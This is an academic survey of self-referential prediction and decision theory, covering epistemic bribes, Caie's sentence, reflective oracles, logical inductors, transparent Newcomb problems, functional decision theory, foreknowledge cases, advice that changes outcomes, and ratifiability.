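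Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, call this an "epistemic bribe". They note that whether accepting it improves Emily's overall accuracy depends on the measure of accuracy, but that for any measure there is a possible case where it does. With squared error, it does when there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Almost nobody thinks it would be rational for Emily to deny that there is a child in front of her. Greaves considered several versions of epistemic decision theory, including evidential and causal ones, and found none that matched intuition in every case.

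#### Caie's sentence

In the same year, Michael Caie used a self-referential sentence to argue that accuracy can require a person to break the laws of probability. The sentence, S, is "My credence in S is below 1/2". It is true if the person's credence in S is below 1/2 and false otherwise.

Her error is lowest when her credence is exactly 1/2 in S and 1 in its negation. S is then false, so her error is 0.25 on S and zero on the negation. Any credence below 1/2 makes S true and gives her an error above 0.25 on S. But credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and hers add up to 1.5. If she follows that rule, the best she can do is 1/2 in each, with a total error of 0.5.

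This conflicts with a well-known defence of the probability laws. In 1998 James Joyce argued that for any credences that break the laws, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. The first two rows of the table show his argument applied to Caie's case.

| Credences in S and not-S | Error if S is true | Error if S is false | Error once the credences have settled S |
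| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credences 1/4 and 3/4 have a smaller error than 1/2 and 1 in both middle columns. But if she switched to them, her credence in S would be below 1/2, so S would become true and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Joyce's argument compares credences while holding the facts fixed, whereas Caie's takes into account how the credences affect the facts.

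### Accuracy as an aim or a standard

Which comparison matters depends on whether accuracy is something a believer should try to bring about or a standard for how well her beliefs fit the evidence. Joyce later defended the second view, arguing that a believer shouldn't replace a belief that fits her evidence with one that makes the world easier to be right about.

Konek and Levinstein argue for it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the list, and acts are good if they change the world to match the desires. Beliefs are like the record. They are good if they match the world, and a belief is no better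 for having made itself true.

They turn this into two formulas. The value of an act in a possible world is the world's desirability multiplied by the factor by which the act would raise the world's probability. Averaging this over all worlds gives the expected utility of causal decision theory. The value of a state of belief in a possible world is its accuracy there. Averaging this using the believer's present credences gives expected accuracy, which does not include the effects of adopting the belief.

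If Emily has taken the bribe, she is wrong about one child, and she knows that a different set of credences, with credence 1 for all eleven children, is more accurate because it is right about every child. But if she adopted those credences, each of the other ten children would come out with probability 1/2, and her expected error would rise from 1 to 5. Konek and Levinstein conclude that if accuracy is all she wants, taking the bribe is her best act, but the beliefs she ends up with are irrational. This seems right about Emily, who is in much the same position as someone paid to believe something false.

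Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy arguments for the probability laws, and for updating by conditioning on new evidence, succeed only in a decision theory that is not consequentialist, meaning one that doesn't rank beliefs by the results of adopting them. So anyone who uses accuracy to justify those laws can't also treat it as a goal like any other. Konek and Levinstein still call their view consequentialist, because it ranks beliefs by how much of a good they contain, but they agree that the effects of adopting a belief don't count.

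The same choice separates the two forecasts in the previous section. A fixed point meets the standard of fit, and a performatively optimal forecast comes from treating accuracy as an aim. But more than one belief may fit, or none. The man at the chasm can have any credence and be right about his chances, and his evidence doesn't settle which one to have. No credence in S fits, because a believer who knows her credence exactly can work out whether S is true, and then that credence is wrong. The forecaster in the Covid-19 example was in the same position.

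Catrin Campbell-Moore argued in 2015 that Caie's case is not a good reason to abandon the probability laws, because his way of counting accuracy has other consequences that are hard to accept. In the imps example, if the children responded to Emily's credence that it is either raining or not raining, she would even have to disbelieve a logical truth. In other work, Campbell-Moore allows some self-referential sentences to have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Like Heitzig's sets, this avoids choosing a number when none fits, but it doesn't settle how someone should bet on S.

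### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists face a version of Caie's sentence when a program can consult a predictor about itself. Suppose a program queries the predictor about whether the program is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program always prints 0 if the predictor always answers yes, and always prints 1 if it always answers no.

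Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that a predictor can get around this by randomising. Their oracle is a mathematical object that answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may toss coins and consult the same oracle, even about themselves. For programs that always finish, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

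For the contrary program, p is 1/2. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. This probability equals p, which is the only case where the oracle may randomise, so the oracle's behaviour is consistent. If the program instead asks whether its probability of printing 1 exceeds 70%, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time. The program then prints 1 in the other 70% of runs, which again matches the threshold.

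The program still outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer on every run, so anyone who knows the program and sees that answer can predict the output perfectly. The oracle is correct only about the program's probabilities. Perdomo's randomised forecasts have the same limitation.

Fallenstein and her co-authors used Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer consistently about all programs at once. Kakutani's version also covers a function that takes a range of values at one point, provided the range has no gaps. Letting the oracle randomise at the threshold creates such a range, which replaces the jump with a vertical line that has to cross the diagonal.

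Their main application was to games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each would like to predict the other, but a firm prediction would be self-defeating. If both players use a reflective oracle to work out which side has the better expected payoff, each shows heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The construction guarantees a consistent answer, but in a game with several equilibria, different reflective oracles lead to different ones.

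Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed, in 2016, that a program can approximate some reflective oracle by giving answers that eventually stop changing, although there is no general way to tell when they have stopped. They used this to solve the *grain of truth* problem in game theory. A player who learns by Bayes' rule must give some probability in advance to what the other players actually do, which is difficult if they are learning about her with equally complex methods. With a reflective oracle, one can define a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies as well as the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the solution in 2025 to a wide range of games that unfold over time, and applied it to agents that predict their own future actions.

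### Logical inductors

A reflective oracle has to be consistent from the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, instead describes a predictor that improves over time and gets arbitrarily close to a reasonable answer. Each day, this *logical inductor* sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence in a formal language that can express mathematics and facts about computer programs, including the inductor's own. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so the price works as a probability. The defining requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this requirement, but it is far too slow to use.

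Suppose traders bet each day on a new sentence: "Today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share makes 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share makes 90 cents. If the price kept straying from 80 cents by some fixed amount, a trader could profit without limit by buying when it was too low and selling when it was too high. So the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents. The same reasoning works for any threshold p.

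Each day's sentence is still either true or false, depending on whether the price is even slightly below 80 cents. The definition stops a trader from buying only when the price is below 80 cents by requiring her orders to change continuously with the price. She can't buy a full share at 79.9999 cents and sell one at 80. As the price approaches 80 cents from either side, her orders become almost the same. Perdomo needed the same restriction for his tests.

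A trader can still buy one share every day regardless of the price. She would make about 10 cents a day forever if the sentences were true on 90% of days, and a trader who sold every day would make the same if they were true on only 70%. So the long-run frequency of true sentences has to keep coming back to about 80%. To any trader limited in this way, each sentence looks like a coin toss with an 80% chance of heads.

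When p is 1/2, this is Caie's sentence, and a logical inductor handles it differently from Caie. The prices of S and its negation both tend to 50 cents. Caie's more accurate combination would be 50 cents for S and a dollar for the negation. But exactly one of the two shares pays out, so a trader could sell both for $1.50 and never owe more than $1. The traders take each day's prices as given, as Joyce's argument takes the facts as given. The logical inductor therefore obeys the laws of probability in the limit, but its squared error on the pair is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

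A logical inductor also avoids the contradiction that arises if a believer knows her own credence exactly. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that it learns its own current prices, but only to within a small margin. It can be almost certain that the price of S is between 49 and 51 cents without being certain which side of 50 it is on, and the truth of S depends on which side. People might plausibly handle Caie's sentence the same way, since few know their credences to several decimal places.

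These results hold in the long run and put no useful limit on how wrong the prices may be on any particular day. They also concern only beliefs. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and in some of them the environment contains a description of the agent. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and predict a reward for it. The agent keeps testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and follows the ones whose recommendations yield the predicted rewards. When such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, they may settle on many different outcomes, including cooperation in some games where each could gain in a single round by defecting.

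## Agents who are told a prediction of their own choice

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the predictor expects her to do. In *transparent Newcomb*, she can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. The first box holds 1,000 dollars. The predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in the second if he expects her to take only that box, and leaves it empty if he expects her to take both, so she can work out his prediction from what she sees. She is in the same position as the depositor who reads in her newspaper that she will withdraw her savings on Monday.

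### The four policies

A *policy* specifies what an agent does for each thing she might see. This agent might see a full box or an empty one, and in either case she can take one box or both, so she has four possible policies.

| Policy | Predictions that would come true | Winnings if the prediction is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take one box | "one box" | 1,000,000 |
| Always take both boxes | "both boxes" | 1,000 |
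| Conformist: one box if full, both if empty | either | 1,000,000 or 1,000 |
| Contrarian: both boxes if full, one if empty | neither | none, since no prediction is true |

Each policy is a reaction function with only two possible forecasts. If p = 1 stands for the announcement that she will take one box and p = 0 for the announcement that she will take both, the four functions are f(p) = 1, f(p) = 0, f(p) = p and f(p) = 1 − p. The middle column of the table lists their fixed points.

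The agent's policy therefore limits what an accurate predictor can tell her. If she always takes one box, he has to show her a full box to be right. If she is a conformist, he is right whether he fills the box or not, so he could save money by leaving it empty. If she is a contrarian, he is wrong either way. When he fills the box, she takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000 dollars, and when he leaves it empty, she takes only that box and gets nothing.

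A small change to the rules removes both oddities. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the predictor fills the box if and only if he believes that the agent would take only that box if she saw that both boxes were full. Each of the four policies determines what the agent would do in that case. The conformist now gets the million. The contrarian sees an empty box and takes only that box, but the predictor wasn't wrong, because he predicted only what she would do if the box were full. The calculations below use this rule.

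### What the decision theories recommend

Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in them. EDT recommended taking one box when the prediction was hidden, because doing so was evidence that the million was there. Now that she can see the million, her choice gives no further evidence about it, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes, which gets her 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000.

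*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) works through both calculations and points out that the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so he leaves the box empty and followers of both theories get 1,000 dollars. If he is 99% reliable, they can expect 11,000 dollars, the same as two-boxers in the original problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that the argument that one-boxers end up richer can now be used against EDT as well as CDT. A follower of EDT could expect 990,000 dollars when the prediction was hidden, so she would have good reason to pay for a blindfold.

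Followers of either theory would willingly commit in advance to leaving the 1,000 dollars behind. An *updateless* agent doesn't need to commit in advance, because even after looking at the boxes she follows the policy she would have wanted to commit to before she looked.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) combines this idea with a different view of what depends on a choice. It treats the choice as the output of a calculation, which the predictor has also worked through. The agent asks what would follow if the calculation gave one output or the other when its input is a full box. Assume that she would take both boxes if the second were empty, since she would otherwise get nothing. With a 99% reliable predictor, the two outputs are worth:

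- one box on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- both boxes on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

FDT therefore recommends the conformist's policy. Its followers earn slightly more than they would with a hidden prediction, because if the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, they see this and take the 1,000 dollars. With these prizes, the policy earns more on average than always taking both boxes as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

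*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares the problem to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a less fanciful case. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying, so under CDT she would refuse. A driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert.

### Giving up the thousand dollars

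The obvious objection to taking only one box is that an agent who can see the million knowingly gives up 1,000 dollars. When the prediction was hidden, she could defend this choice by saying that she didn't know whether the million was there. Now she knows that the boxes together contain 1,001,000 dollars and that nobody will remove any of it if she takes both.

Defenders of FDT reply that agents who would take the extra 1,000 dollars hardly ever get the chance, because the predictor offers the choice between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 dollars almost exclusively to people who will turn down the larger sum. *Functional Decision Theory* also rejects the objection's comparison, which changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. The paper likens this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If the agent's calculation had a different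 output, the predictor would probably have foreseen it. So when the agent considers taking both boxes, she should imagine that the second box is probably empty, even though she is looking at a million dollars.

A critic is likely to object to that last step, because the agent knows that the box is full and so seems to have no reason to evaluate an option by supposing that it is empty. FDT's answer relies on an account of what else would be different if a calculation had a different output. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that there is no general account of this, and calls the gap perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Its calculation for the boxes assumes what else would be different.

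As in the original problem, causal theorists can agree that the policy is a good one to have and still call the act irrational. The size of the winnings doesn't settle whether we should judge the rationality of the policy or of the single act.

Judging policies doesn't always require the agent to give something up. *Functional Decision Theory* also discusses a blackmailer who never lies and who knows whether a woman's house has termites. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. Under EDT she pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter whenever the house is sound, so she loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. If her policy is to refuse, she loses only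 the average termite cost of $10,000. Her policy affects when she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. Under both CDT and FDT, she refuses.

### A device that defies every prediction

The contrarian in the table is a version of an older puzzle, the *paradox of predictability*, which Michael Scriven, Donald MacKay and other philosophers and scientists debated in the 1960s and 1970s. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a short version. At a fixed time, a predictor prints a 0 or a 1 as its prediction of which number a device will choose. The device then reads the printout and always chooses the other number. Let P be the printed number and A the device's choice. The prediction is correct if P = A, but A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible.

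A very simple computer program can reverse its input, so the device doesn't need free will or even a mind. The equation has no solution even when Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor perfect information and unlimited computing power.

Rummens and Cuypers argue that this is consistent with determinism, the view that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The device's choice can already be fixed even if a predictor cannot correctly announce it to the device. They distinguish two kinds of predictor. An observer outside the universe could calculate what the device will do, because the calculation would not affect the device. A predictor inside the universe has to print an answer, and the printout is one of the causes of the choice.

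Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The device will then choose 1, and anyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But if the predictor prints 1 instead, the device will choose 0. Determinism fixes what the device will do after each possible announcement, but it doesn't guarantee that any announcement will be correct. Some published forecasts had no fixed point for the same reason.

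Rummens and Cuypers use this account to criticise earlier explanations. Scriven thought the paradox revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour, but the device need not be human, and everything it does is determined. Alvin Goldman attributed the failure to something the predictor doesn't know, but more knowledge would not remove the contradiction P = not-P. David Lewis and Jane Richardson treated the paradox as partly a race in which the predictor and the device each try to calculate the other's next move and the faster one wins. Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race by setting a deadline for the prediction that leaves the device time to react, because they argue that a predictor that waits until the device can no longer respond is hardly predicting at all.

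Recent work on free will discusses the paradox. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines someone whose policy is to act against any prediction she hears of her own choice, and argues that this kind of freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) denies that the paradox shows a deterministic universe to be unpredictable, and objects to using it to support free will. Some of this disagreement seems to be about what "predictable" means. The device falsifies every prediction it reads, but it doesn't prevent anyone from calculating what it will do.

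#### Predicting in secret

A predictor can keep someone from deliberately defying a prediction by not showing it to her until she has acted. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that the predictor could put the prediction in a sealed envelope for her to open afterwards. The predictor could also send her an encrypted prediction beforehand and withhold the key until she has acted, which proves that the prediction wasn't changed later.

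Even the contrarian is easy to predict if the prediction is kept secret from her. The predictor fills the box, writes "she will take both" on a slip of paper, and seals it in an envelope. The prediction in the envelope is true, although the one that the full box shows her is false. To make the secret prediction, he only has to know how she will respond to the box. A prediction she can see has to remain true after she responds to it, and no such prediction exists for her.

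### News from the future

The predictors discussed so far base their predictions on what an agent is like. Philosophers also consider agents who receive information from the future, for example through a time traveller or a crystal ball. *Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) calls this *foreknowledge*, meaning knowledge of future events that is caused by the events themselves. Even someone who thinks foreknowledge is impossible can ask what a person should do if she has good reason to believe she has it.

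The question is awkward for CDT, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, often using objective chances. David Lewis set such cases aside when he published his version of the theory in 1981. He had no firm views about them, but thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In a letter the next year, he wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in them.

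#### Price's coin

Price (2011) quotes both remarks in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* and argues that Lewis can't set these cases aside. Elsewhere Lewis was clear about how foreknowledge should affect beliefs. Normally a person should be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. But if she somehow learns that 99 of the next 100 tosses will land heads, Lewis thought it would be an obvious blunder to stay at 50%.

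In Price's game, a player makes a free bet on a fair coin. She wins 100 dollars if she bets on heads and is right, and 50 dollars if she bets on tails and is right. At even odds, a bet on heads is worth 50 dollars to her and a bet on tails 25. Then a reliable source with a crystal ball tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. On that evidence, heads is worth 1 dollar and tails 49.50. If she has to bet, Lewis's view of evidence favours tails.

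Price then gives her the option of not betting. The crystal ball now shows only what happens *if* she bets, and Lewis insisted that CDT must not use probabilities conditional on the agent's act. Price concludes that CDT has to go back to 50% and recommend heads. Adding this option would then reverse CDT's advice, even though she has no reason to decline a free bet. He thinks she should follow the evidence in both games and in Newcomb's problem.

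He also proposes to reconcile CDT with this advice by defining causation by its role in guiding choice. Under this definition, an act causes an outcome if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would treat it as evidence for the outcome. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem then does affect whether the million is there, and CDT recommends it. The proposal has to handle cases where correlation clearly isn't causation, such as a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Price answers that a smoker who knows her own desires already has any evidence about the gene that her choice could provide, so choosing to smoke is no further evidence of cancer.

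#### Gallow's defence of CDT

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. In one of his examples, an agent is offered a bet that costs 50 dollars and pays 150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle has already told her that the coin will land tails. If the bet's expected value is calculated with the 50% chance, it is +25 dollars, and CDT recommends a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow attributes this to a wrong account of what would happen if she bet. Her bet doesn't affect the coin, so how it lands should be held fixed when she considers betting. Since it lands tails, she would lose 50 dollars by betting, and CDT recommends refusing.

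The same rule makes the argument from Price's game much weaker. If the player's confidence that she will bet is b, her overall confidence in heads is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). Assuming her choice doesn't affect how the coin lands, betting on heads is better than betting on tails only if this confidence is above one third, which requires b to be below about 34%. But she can't lose by betting, so she should be nearly certain that she will, and CDT then recommends tails whether or not she is allowed to decline.

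In another of Price's versions, tomorrow's coin toss determines whether the opaque box will contain a million dollars, and the crystal ball shows that the coin nearly always lands in favour of people who take only one box. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, but this is the same difficulty it faces in Newcomb's problem, so it isn't specific to foreknowledge.

#### The pauper and the armour

CDT faces a harder case when the agent's choice does affect the event the oracle has foretold. In what Gallow calls Pauper's Problem, a prince will send a pauper into battle tomorrow. Her chance of surviving is 90% if she spends her life savings on armour and 10% if she doesn't. The oracle tells her she will survive. Should she buy the armour?

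Gallow thinks it would be a mistake for her to skip the armour because she will survive anyway. She knows that she will survive, but not that she would survive whatever she did. If she is going to buy the armour, it may be what saves her.

To work out what CDT recommends, Gallow gives each outcome a value: 11 if she lives and keeps her savings, 10 if she lives without them, 1 if she dies with her savings, and 0 if she dies without them. If the oracle is right, either she buys the armour and survives or she goes without it and survives. In each case, Gallow uses the ordinary odds of survival for the choice she doesn't make.

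| What she actually does | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the armour and survives | 10 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |
| Goes without it and survives | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 11 |

If she assigns probability b to buying the armour, buying is worth 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b, and not buying is worth 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b. CDT therefore recommends buying if b is above 1/5 and not buying if b is below it. So if she is already fairly sure what she will do, CDT recommends doing it. If b is between 1/5 and 1/2, CDT recommends buying even though she thinks she probably won't.

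The prophecy should raise b, because people who survive such battles have usually worn armour. If she was evenly undecided before she heard it, Bayes' rule makes her 90% confident afterwards that she will buy. Her b would end up below 1/5 only if she had been more than 97% sure that she wouldn't. In most cases, then, CDT recommends buying the armour. EDT recommends not buying it, because it treats her survival as settled whichever act she considers and so only compares 11 with 10.

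Gallow considers it a defect in CDT that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. But the defect also appears when no oracle tells the agent a prediction. Suppose a fairy godmother predicted which of two cities the agent would visit and left a cake there. CDT recommends going to whichever city the agent expects to visit, because the cake is probably there.

### Whether the prediction covers choices the agent doesn't make

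The argument for saving the money assumes that the oracle would still have been right if the pauper had chosen differently, whereas Gallow's calculation assumes only that the oracle is right about what actually happens. Saying that "the predictor is always right" doesn't settle whether he would have been right had people chosen differently, because his record includes only the choices they actually made.

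*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to the same ambiguity. People who take both boxes assume that the prediction is correct but would have stayed the same, and so been wrong, if they had chosen otherwise. People who take one box assume that it would still have been correct. The paper regards each choice as rational under its own assumption. The fill rule used earlier in this section removes some of the ambiguity by specifying what the predictor does for each policy, including those the agent doesn't have.

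*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) presents a method for solving games on the one-boxers' assumption. The players know the outcome in advance, and would have known a different one if they were going to play differently. The method eliminates any outcome that a player would avoid after foreseeing it, and looks for one that the players bring about by reacting to its prediction. This applies the same fixed-point test to players' choices instead of the frequency of bank runs.

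The assumption causes a problem if an agent applies it to a prediction she has already heard. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars, and the oracle has told her that she will take the 1 dollar. If she assumes that the oracle is right whichever option she considers, she can't coherently consider taking the 100 dollars.

EDT has a technical form of this problem. If the agent is certain that she won't take the 100 dollars, that act has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids this by considering only agents who have some doubt about what they will do.

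*Functional Decision Theory* argues that a little doubt isn't enough. Suppose the agent is almost sure that she will take the 1 dollar, and believes she would take the 100 only if a cosmic ray struck her brain and reversed her choice, in which case she would need a check-up costing 1,000 dollars. Taking the 100 dollars is then evidence of a net loss of 900, so EDT recommends taking the 1 dollar. Her belief about her choice comes true because she acts on it, and she ends up with 99 dollars less than if she had taken the 100.

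Gallow advises the agent to take the 100 dollars. He compares her to someone who knows that he will oversleep and miss an important meeting. This person can't excuse himself by saying that there is no point in getting up, because he knows he will miss the meeting only because he knows he will stay in bed. Likewise, even if the agent knew beforehand that she would take the 1 dollar, this didn't make it inevitable. As she reaches for the 100 dollars, she should become more and more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered what it told her.

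Reuben Stern proposed in 2021 that an agent should instead hold her foreknowledge fixed while she considers each option. Gallow objects with a slightly different prophecy, in which the oracle tells the agent only that she will be 100 dollars richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed, she expects to be 100 dollars richer whichever sum she takes, so Stern's theory permits her to take the 1 dollar.

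## What makes advice best when giving it changes the situation

Suppose a guide knows which of two mountain paths is flooded. The flood doesn't depend on what she says, so the dry path is the best one for a hiker who never meets her, the best one for a hiker who has heard her recommend it, and the best one for her to recommend. Three standards for advice agree here:

- *no-advice*: recommend the act that would be best if nobody had given any advice
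- *self-endorsing*: recommend an act that is best given that the adviser has recommended it and the reader will follow
- *best-results*: send the message that has the best results when people read it

They can disagree when the advice changes the situation. In an invented example, 1,000 drivers cross a river each morning by tunnel or bridge. The tunnel takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers in it, and the bridge takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. Without advice, 400 drivers use the tunnel. A navigation service can tell each driver separately which route to take.

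| Drivers sent to the tunnel | Tunnel (minutes) | Bridge (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice, 400 use it | 18 | 32 | 26.4 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 750 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 625 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 24.4 |

Under the no-advice standard, the service should tell everyone to take the tunnel, which is 14 minutes faster when no advice is given. But if everyone does, the tunnel takes 30 minutes, and a driver who ignored the advice could cross the bridge in 20. Sending 750 drivers to the tunnel is self-endorsing, because nobody would save time by switching. Sending 625 gives the lowest average travel time, but the drivers sent over the bridge would each save about five minutes by taking the tunnel instead.

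### Good results from a false forecast

The message with the best results may also be false. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his risk of a heart attack is p, and the patient takes better care of himself the more the number frightens him. For forecasts up to 30%, his true risk after hearing p is

f(p) = 0.275 − 0.75p

The only forecast the doctor can honestly give is the fixed point of f, which is 0.275/1.75, or about 15.7%. If the doctor says 30% instead, the true risk falls to 5%. Among 1,000 such patients, the false forecast leads to about 107 fewer heart attacks than the honest one, although it overstates the risk sixfold.

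Rewarding the doctor for accuracy wouldn't lead her to either number. Under the quadratic score, she does best by announcing 26%, which lowers the true risk to 8%. She would exaggerate the risk because low risks are easier to predict, and the patient would benefit by luck.

The case for saying 30% depends on which results the doctor counts. A patient who believes her may agree to a risky operation that would make no sense at 5%, or stop saving for old age. If her patients compare notes and find that only one in twenty of those she warned had a heart attack, they will discount her next warning, and f will change. Honesty might have the best results once these harms are counted. But that depends on the harms being large enough, whereas someone who thinks an adviser owes people the truth would object to the 30% even if the harms were small.

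### Death in Damascus

In the drivers' example, the service could find advice that was still right after everyone followed it. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a problem in which no such advice exists. They based it on an old story. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) dates versions of the story back to at least the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

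Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. His choice can't change the book, but it is strong evidence of which city the book lists.

Let avoiding Death be worth 10 to him and meeting Death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost him 1.

| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
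| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Now suppose the man asks an adviser where to go and will do whatever she says, and that the book's predictions took this into account. Whichever city she recommends, he would have done better in the other. If she says "Aleppo", the book lists Aleppo, so he gets −1 and would have got 10 by staying in Damascus. If she says "Damascus", the book lists Damascus, so he gets 0 and would have got 9 by going to Aleppo.

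The best-results standard can still be used to choose the advice if Death writes his book after hearing it. "Stay" then leads to 0 and "go" to −1, so "stay" is the better message. But the man who follows it does worse than if he had ignored it, because the book is already finished when he acts.

An adviser may need more than better information. Gallow imagines a friend who knows where Death is waiting, and who can see that one city is much better for the traveller than the other. But if the friend told the traveller which city was safe and he went there, the book that predicts where he will go would be wrong. The book can't always be right if a friend reads it and tells the traveller how to avoid Death, and he follows the advice. For the same reason, nobody can correctly announce a prediction to a device that does the opposite of whatever is predicted.

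### Ratifiable acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had a condition for choices that matches self-endorsement in advice. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he called an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. To test an act A, the agent supposes that she has decided on A, and works out how likely each state of the world K then is. Using those probabilities, she compares performing A with performing each alternative B. The act A is ratifiable if, for every B,

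Σ P(K | decides on A) × U(A, K) ≥ Σ P(K | decides on A) × U(B, K)

where U(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K, and the sums run over all the states. The decision counts as evidence on both sides of the comparison, while the act is free to vary. Replacing "decides on A" with "has been advised to do A and will" turns this into the condition for self-endorsing advice.

In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take one box, the million is probably there, and she would get $1,000 more by taking both. Both cities are ratifiable in the case of the fairy godmother's cake, and neither is in Death in Damascus. A problem can therefore have one, several or no ratifiable recommendations, just as there can be one, several or no forecasts that would come true if published.

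A ratifiable act may not be the most profitable one to recommend. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a demon who predicts which of three boxes someone will take. One box is transparent and always holds £100.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

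Someone who has decided on red should expect more from green, and someone who has decided on green should expect more from either of the other boxes. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, since every box holds £100 if the demon predicted that the transparent one would be chosen. But if the demon fills the boxes after hearing an adviser whose client always obeys, she can get her client £120 by saying "red" and only £100 by saying "transparent". After taking red, the client could complain only that the green box held £130.

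### Deliberation that ends in a tie

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that causal decision theory (CDT) gives bad advice about unstable choices. In one of his examples, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would hit, so CDT recommends shooting. But she also knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it. Egan considers shooting irrational because, if she shoots, she should expect to miss.

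Armendt replies that Egan has applied the advice at the wrong time. Shooting was the right recommendation for Mary's original beliefs. As she leans towards shooting, she gets evidence that she has the lesion, and once she thinks a miss more likely than a hit, CDT's recommendation changes to not shooting. If she then settles on not shooting, she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks good again. On his view, CDT always uses the agent's current beliefs, so its recommendation may change at each stage, and each one is correct when given. He grants that people would stop listening to an adviser who kept changing his mind, but thinks it matters whether the adviser does so for no reason or because new information keeps arriving.

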